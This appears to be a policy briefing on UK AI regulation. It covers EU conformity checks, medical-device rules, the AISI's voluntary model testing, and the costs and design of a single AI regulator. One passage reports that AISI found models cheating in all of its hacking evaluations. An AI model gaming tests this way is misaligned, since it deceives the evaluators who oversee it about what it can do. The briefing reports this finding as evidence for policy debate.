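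### How the EU checks high-risk AI

The EU is a natural source of evidence because its AI Act also sorts AI mainly by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people remotely from their faces. Before putting a system for one of these uses on the market, the provider (the company that supplies it) must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

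For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider does the check itself. The list has eight headings, ranging from biometrics to the justice system. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for headings two to eight, which cover recruitment, education, benefits, credit, policing and migration. Internal control does not involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

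Internal control consists of three checks, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It examines its own technical documents to see whether the product complies. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match those documents. It then signs a declaration and may sell the product across the EU.

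Biometric systems may need a check by an outside assessor, called a notified body. A provider can choose to do the check itself instead, but only if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

Self-assessment makes a company look for faults while it can still fix them cheaply, and it leaves a record that the authorities can demand later. A company that signs a false declaration risks a fine and an order to withdraw the product. But nobody outside the company has to read the record before the product goes on sale, and a company that never thought to compare the product's results for men and women may sign in good faith. For recruitment software, the EU therefore requires companies to do the assessment before release but leaves most outside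 checking until afterwards, a position between the committee's and the minister's.

None of this has been properly tested, because the duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. In June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts or medical devices. One reason was that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

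In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the June changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought itself time with the delay. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Supporters of the committee could instead conclude from the delay that a British regulator with the power to refuse a product would need an agreed measure of how much unfairness is too much. Europe's standards bodies have spent more than three years on questions of this sort. If a Bill required approval before such a measure existed, the regulator would have to improvise or applicants would have to wait.

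### AI in medical devices

Britain already has one regime that checks some AI before use. Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as finding signs of lung cancer on X-rays. The MHRA oversees these devices but does not license each one as it does medicines. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, the manufacturer of a device in the lowest risk class declares that it complies and registers it with the MHRA. For higher classes, an approved body, usually a private company that the MHRA has authorised, examines the manufacturer's quality system and evidence. Great Britain also accepts many devices that have passed the EU's checks.

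After the sale, manufacturers must monitor their devices and report serious incidents to the MHRA, which can order a product off the market. Manufacturers that make an important change to the design may have to go back to the approved body.

This system is less demanding than Chakrabarti's comparison might suggest, and it has known weaknesses for software. The regulations date from a time when few people expected software to make diagnoses, and they leave much of it in the lowest class, where manufacturers assess their own products. The MHRA has proposed moving more software into higher classes, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a general chatbot that answers questions about chest pain is not normally a medical device if its developer does not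 present it as one.

Medical devices also show that early checks can miss serious faults. A pulse oximeter clips on to a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Regulators let these devices on to the market for decades. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared their readings with blood samples. When the device gave an apparently acceptable reading, oxygen was dangerously low in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients, against 3.6% from white patients. A review for the British government, led by Dame Margaret Whitehead, confirmed the problem with skin colour in 2024 and found that AI devices could be unfair too.

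The regime required oximeters to be accurate but was not strict enough about which patients they had to be accurate for. A better test would have found the fault, and it needed only blood samples from enough patients with dark skin. Early checks could therefore help against discrimination, but the regulator has to know which comparison is needed and require it.

If Parliament did introduce prior approval, it would have to avoid making hospitals' suppliers go through it twice. The EU dealt with this overlap in its June changes. According to the Council notice in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the changes allow the EU to limit the AI Act's application where the law on medical devices, toys or lifts already has similar requirements for AI.

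### What AISI's voluntary testing has achieved

Narayan responded to the lack of prior approval by pointing to AISI, a government team that tests models before release but cannot block them. Its best-known success came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. But Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos, so the episode does not show what would happen if AISI and a developer disagreed.

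In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking skills, so an examiner has to find out how a model passed a test as well as whether it did. In another study, AISI found that recent open-weight models from China matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Blocking one closed model might therefore only delay a danger by some months, though that could be enough time to repair the systems most at risk.

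The public cannot tell how complete AISI's access is. In January the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

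Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only, without giving AISI access beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and that similar organisations in the United States did get access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI.

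Britain risks losing access to frontier models if it relies on goodwill, just as Jonathan Reynolds argued in December that it might if it legislated. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 when no British law required anything of it. A law might not have worked better, since Anthropic could have responded to a compulsory test by leaving British partners out of the launch, but it would at least have had to give something up.

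Even when developers cooperate, they set the terms. Some outside evaluators get less than a week with a model, while others get more than 20 working days, which lets them design their own tests and repeat them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared how companies arrange external testing. At Google DeepMind, the company's own experts rated the severity of what paid outsiders had found. xAI said it had commissioned external tests but did not name the testers. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but AISI can test only what they choose to give it.

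AISI's record also mostly covers hacking, weapons and weak safeguards. It is good evidence that officials can examine a foundation model before release, but it gives almost no indication of whether they would notice a model that counts career breaks against people.

### What each side has to show

Supporters of prior approval need to show that a check can find harms to rights that would otherwise appear only once a system is in use. They have a fair case for harms that form a pattern. The police database software is the clearest example. A test revealed how often it misidentified black women, but by Ellen Lefley's account police had already been using it for more than a year. HMRC's travel records would have failed an equally simple check.

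The case for stopping a system before it is used is weaker where the harm comes from what people do with it. No laboratory test could have predicted which parts of London the police would choose for their live cameras. Tests can also miss rare harms. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million could pass a very thorough test and still encourage self-harm several times a day if enough people used it.

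Defenders of the present system have to show that enforcement comes soon enough to repair the damage. Breeze told the committee that many people had doubted pornography sites would introduce age checks, but that services did so after the legal deadline in July 2025, without needing a licence. A clear duty with a heavy penalty can make companies change a product before a regulator brings a case. Such a duty works better when breaches are visible, though, and while anyone can check whether a site asks for proof of age, a ranking's bias towards men can't be seen from outside.

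Regulators and courts have been slow when they have had to act case by case, as in Ofcom's investigation of X and Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police. Although HMRC can repay child benefit and apologise, an employer cannot give back a job that went to someone else two years ago, and no court can undo a wrongful arrest.

Organisations also come to depend on the systems they use, which makes a late order to stop more disruptive. Sir Desmond Swayne asked Narayan how a public service would continue if its AI turned out to break the law. Narayan supposed that the old system might have to keep running while the department moved to a new one. He agreed with Swayne that a back-up mattered, but did not say that departments had to have one. A regulator that finds a fault in a benefits system may therefore have to let it keep making unlawful decisions for a time, because switching it off would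 leave claimants without payments.

The case for checking a system before use is stronger for recruitment software or police face matching than for a general chatbot, because a modest test can reveal faults in these tools that the people affected cannot see, and the tools' decisions are hard to reverse. Nobody knows how often a regulator would catch such faults. The EU will not begin to supply evidence until December 2027, and most of it will come from companies that assessed themselves. Ministers could get evidence sooner by taking recruitment software that British employers already use, running the tests an approval body would run, and comparing the results with what happened to the people who applied.

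## Whether one regulator would work better than many, and at what cost

Prior approval depends on tests that a new AI regulator could run, as could the EHRC and the ICO if they had more money. Supporters of a single regulator usually argue that it would coordinate the others, make better use of scarce experts, give the public one place to complain and make the rules clearer for business. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of the benefits don't require a new body.

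### Coordination

With a central AI regulator, each existing regulator would coordinate with one body instead of with all the others. But some pairs, such as the ICO and the EHRC, would still have to talk to each other, with the AI regulator now involved too. The AI regulator would save work only if it could decide which regulator leads.

Spain has tried something close to the committee's idea. It was the first EU country to set up an agency solely to supervise AI, which began work in 2024. But the bill the government published in March 2025 to enforce the EU's AI Act also gave roles to the data protection authority for biometrics, the central bank for credit scoring and the electoral board for systems that could affect elections. A dedicated AI regulator is likely to end up as the leading body among several, even where the government starts out wanting a single regulator.

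In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of foundation models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, including products built on those models. This makes sense because a developer sells the same model in 27 countries, and 27 separate investigations would be wasteful, but an authority that checks recruitment software needs to know national employment law. Each government chooses its own authorities, and many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. The EU's arrangement suggests that a single regulator would be most useful for foundation models.

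South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, gives most of the enforcement to the science ministry, so one body is in charge but it isn't independent. The government also promised not to fine companies for at least a year, so the law has produced little evidence about enforcement.

### Scarce expertise

British regulators have very different resources. Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom had around 100 technology experts in addition to its 60 or so AI specialists. The ICO has roughly 1,000 staff, but they cover personal data across the whole economy. The EHRC's budget has been frozen at £17.1 million, the minimum it needed for its statutory functions in 2012, and it has since taken on other work, such as gender pay gap reporting. Mary-Ann Stephenson expected only a small cost-of-living increase the following year.

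Ministers have given regulators small amounts of extra money for AI work. In 2024 the Commons science committee called the £10 million provided "clearly insufficient", according to UKAuthority. Divided equally among the 13 regulators the government consulted, that would have been about £770,000 each. *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, a government announcement from September 2025, promised another £2.7 million, but much of that was to help regulators use AI themselves, rather than test products such as recruitment software. The energy regulator, for example, would develop a tool to approve clean energy projects faster.

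One attraction of a single regulator is that it could pool experts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) assumed that 61 regulators, with an average of 300 staff, would each need 0.2% more people to apply the government's AI principles voluntarily, or just over half a post each. Someone working half the week could read guidance and attend meetings but could hardly test a product. Together, the posts would make a respectable team of about 37 engineers, statisticians and lawyers.

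A new regulator would still have to find these people. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. He also announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, which will need similar people. If an AI regulator recruited 20 of Ofcom's 60 AI specialists, it would gain expertise, but Ofcom would lose a third of its specialists while ministers were preparing to extend Ofcom's remit to more chatbots.

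Moving engineers to a central body could also separate them from the people who know each sector. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic article on the 2023 white paper, argues that a sector-led approach could produce rules suited to each sector's context. Secondments from the central body would reduce this problem.

Regulators can also use experts they do not employ. William Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO can use its new powers to require a technical report from a third party, at the expense of the company under investigation. Parliament could give the EHRC the same power. The EHRC would still need someone to choose the right questions and recognise a poor answer, but one or two good specialists might be enough.

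### One place to complain

A single point of contact is easier to justify. Stephenson said that when a system fails, a person needs to know "who do I go to to get it resolved?" The Uber Eats driver whom the EHRC supported had no obvious answer to that question.

Companies already get more help finding their way around the regulators than individuals do, although someone such as a rejected job applicant will struggle more. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has run an AI and Digital Hub, where firms could get advice on their obligations from its member regulators. Sanchez-Graells noted in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* that a review by the government's chief scientific adviser had accepted the need for a single point of contact, mainly for industry's convenience, but had not proposed a single AI regulator. He preferred one AI authority that would run sandboxes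 and bring in the relevant sector regulator for each project.

A shared complaints desk could meet part of this need without a new regulator. It could send complaints about personal data to the ICO and complaints about social networks to Ofcom. But it would have nowhere to send a complaint about a problem that no regulator covers, such as a landlord's software giving people lower scores for having old phones.

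An AI regulator would also need enough staff to handle the submissions it receives. The EHRC received over 50,000 responses to a consultation on one of its codes of practice, compared with about 500 for an earlier draft. Stephenson said that without AI to group them into themes, the work would have taken several years or several hundred thousand pounds. A regulator that invited complaints about any automated decision in the country could easily face the same problem every month.

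### Clearer rules for business

Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* argues that regulatory uncertainty reduces business confidence and investment, and that the 2023 white paper did not remove it. Malcolm reported a related criticism of sandboxes, that companies want answers from every relevant regulator but a sandbox run by one regulator cannot provide them.

Not all companies think a central regulator would be clearer. The government commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to compare a central AI regulator with changes to sector regulation. The firms interviewed for its report, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023), expected sector regulators to explain requirements more clearly, because those regulators understand what companies in their field need. The sample was small, with seven AI businesses in interviews and seven in a workshop.

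Both views are plausible because they fit different companies. A firm that makes only software for reading X-rays already knows the medicines regulator and would gain little from a second one. But one selling the same model to hospitals, banks and employers has to understand three sets of rules, and would benefit from a single body that could explain what those rules have in common. The ICO's planned code on automated decisions may help both kinds of firm, but only where personal data is involved. Malcolm said it would bring together guidance for different contexts.

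Some people want a central body because it could relax rules. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the government on its 2025 AI action plan, suggested a body with statutory power to override sector regulations by licensing trials of AI products. According to Pinsent Masons, it would also take on liability for the risks. A single regulator can therefore protect rights or help get products to market, depending on the duties Parliament gives it.

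### How long a new regime takes

The Online Safety Act is a useful precedent because Parliament gave an existing regulator, Ofcom, a large new job. Ministers proposed the regime in a white paper in April 2019, and the Act became law in October 2023. The first duties took effect in March 2025, and Ofcom began investigating individual services the following month. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information, its first fine under the Act.

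It therefore took six and a half years to get from a proposal to a small fine, including about four and a half years before the Act became law. That part of the delay could affect any design that needs legislation, including Lord Harper's short Act for existing regulators. The other two years are a fairer measure of how long it takes to write codes and start enforcing them.

A new AI regulator would probably need longer to prepare than Ofcom did. Ofcom already had offices, lawyers and a board, and ministers had confirmed it as the online safety regulator in 2020, so it could recruit before the Online Safety Act passed. Ministers could give an AI regulator a similar start by setting it up in shadow form. They did this with the Digital Markets Unit, which began work inside the Competition and Markets Authority in April 2021, three years before Parliament passed the Act giving it its powers.

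In the June 2026 Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe suggested beginning with a commission like the Warnock committee on human fertilisation and embryology. The committee started work in 1982 and reported in 1984. Parliament legislated in 1990, and a single specialist regulator began licensing fertility clinics in 1991. The regulator has lasted, which supports Harding's view that careful preparation builds public trust. But the process took nine years, which is a long time in AI given that ChatGPT has existed for only four.

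The delay matters less where no regulator exists, as in recruitment, because there is no existing protection to disrupt.

### What a regulator would cost

No government has published a cost estimate for the committee's proposal. When a peer asked in June 2025 what an AI regulation body would cost each year, Vallance (2025) replied in *Arms Length Bodies* that the government was "unable to provide an estimate of cost" until it had finished developing its policy. Two official studies from March 2023 did estimate the cost of a central AI regulator of some kind.

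| Study | Central AI regulator | Existing regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 300 staff; £17.5 million to set up, then £34.9 million a year | £4.3 million a year, or £12.2 million with a central support team |
| Frontier Economics | 500 staff; £38 million to set up, then about £50 million a year | 458 extra staff, costing about £46 million a year |

By the department's figures, a central regulator would cost about eight times as much to run as the cheapest alternative, but by Frontier Economics' figures the two routes would cost nearly the same. Most of the difference comes from how many extra staff each study assumed existing regulators would need. Both spread the work over 61 regulators, but the department assumed that each would need 0.2% more staff, or 0.3% with the support team and a legal duty to consider the principles. Frontier Economics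 assumed 1.5%, and a larger average workforce. Relying on existing regulators is therefore much cheaper only if they do much less extra work on AI than a central body would.

Even £50 million may be too low. The National Audit Office found in 2023 that Ofcom expected to spend £169 million by March 2025 to prepare for and implement the online safety regime, when enforcement was only beginning. The department based its estimate of running costs on an average of £106,000 per employee, which has to cover salaries, offices and legal fees. AISI has advertised senior technical posts paying up to £145,000. A regulator with many such specialists would cost more per head than the older regulators that officials used to calculate that average.

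The department estimated that its central regulator option would cost £7.6 billion over ten years. The regulator itself accounted for about £385 million, or 5%, and nearly all the rest fell on companies, including £6.7 billion for complying with new duties. Officials copied those duties from the EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 and assumed that every AI company and 40% of businesses that had adopted AI would have to act.

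The £7.6 billion is therefore mainly an estimate of what EU-style duties would cost, and companies would pay much the same if 61 regulators enforced them. The estimate is somewhat relevant to the committee's Bill, since Rijo reports that the committee sees the EU's Act as a possible starting point. But the committee also wants prior approval, which could cost more than self-assessment, and ministers could lower the cost by limiting the high-risk category. The number of businesses using AI has also grown since officials made their estimate.

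The department set only £57 million of benefits against these costs, because it counted extra sales from greater public trust but put no monetary value on the harm that regulation would prevent. It said that the central regulator would benefit consumers more than any other option, which the headline loss of £7.5 billion does not reflect.

Parliament could make companies pay for the regulator. If the 3,269 AI businesses in the department's estimate shared £34.9 million equally, each would pay about £10,700 a year, which would be negligible for Google but might matter to a start-up with three employees. A revenue threshold like Ofcom's would put the cost on the largest developers. Ofcom's online safety fees fall on companies with at least £250 million of relevant worldwide revenue, with an exemption for those that earn little in the UK.

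### Growth and trust

The committee answers the growth objection in its summary, saying that its proposals need not compromise growth from AI "where it can be done safely". It also quotes a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." The committee holds that good regulation can help growth, but also that some growth is not worth having. Given its safety condition, it would presumably accept losing a profitable product that could not be made safe.

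The net cost of regulation depends heavily on how it affects the use of AI. Using OECD figures, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. One per cent of that gain would be £4 billion a year, or roughly £1.2 billion at the bottom of the OECD's range. The department's central regulator option would have cost about £0.9 billion a year on average, including compliance. A law could therefore pay for itself if it made people slightly more willing to use AI. If it slightly slowed companies' adoption, the lost output could exceed the compliance costs.

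There is some evidence that earlier regulation reduced investment. Frontier Economics cites research which found that venture capital funding for European technology firms fell by a double-digit percentage relative to American ones after the EU's GDPR took effect. Frontier Economics used the rise in policy uncertainty at that time to model the effect of a central AI regulator. It estimated that the share of capital that small AI firms invest each year, normally 13% to 16%, would fall by about 0.9 percentage points for two years.

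For sector regulation, Frontier Economics assumed that uncertainty would rise by half as much, partly because of what the firms had told it. Its finding that sector regulation would cost the industry less depends on that assumption. The largest losses in its model came from banning products. This is a reason to draft the committee's bans on emotion inference and profiling precisely, but it does not favour one regulator or many, because the losses were the same whichever body imposed the ban.

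Frontier Economics also found that greater consumer trust could offset some of the losses, but called this result indicative because nobody had studied the effect properly. Later surveys show that trust is low but don't prove that regulation would raise it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 42% of British respondents were willing to trust AI and 80% thought it needed regulation.

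Businesses often have more basic reasons than regulation for not using AI. In a 2023 survey of firms, published by the Office for National Statistics in 2025, 39% had difficulty identifying a use for it, 21% mentioned cost and 16% mentioned a lack of skills. A new regulator would do little about any of these. But a firm that has not yet found a use for AI has had no reason to worry about the rules, so regulation might still harm it once it finds one.

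Better-funded regulators might help growth directly, because a company that needs a regulator's decision may lose more from a slow answer than from a strict one. MLex (2025) reports that a Lords committee wanted the government to give existing digital regulators the resources to understand AI and help companies within their remits.

The growth duty raises a different problem. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that protecting people and encouraging adoption need not conflict. But he distinguished between a regulator that avoids stifling growth unnecessarily and one that must actively promote innovation, and saw "a clear tension" between the two. An AI regulator with a duty to promote the industry might hesitate to reject the industry's products. The risk would be greater with a single regulator, because there might be no other body with the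 expertise to challenge it if it grew too close to developers.

### What the public wants

Lord Holmes cites 89% support for an independent regulator. A survey of 3,513 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, gives more detail about what people want. In that survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

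That last question comes close to the committee's case for a power to stop dangerous systems, but it mentions "the government or regulators", so it does not show whether people would prefer a new body. The earlier survey asked about 4,000 adults in Britain who should be responsible for making sure that AI is used safely. The most popular answer, chosen by 62%, was an independent regulator. But the ICO, Ofcom and the EHRC are also independent regulators, so people who chose it might be content with any of them if it had the power to act.
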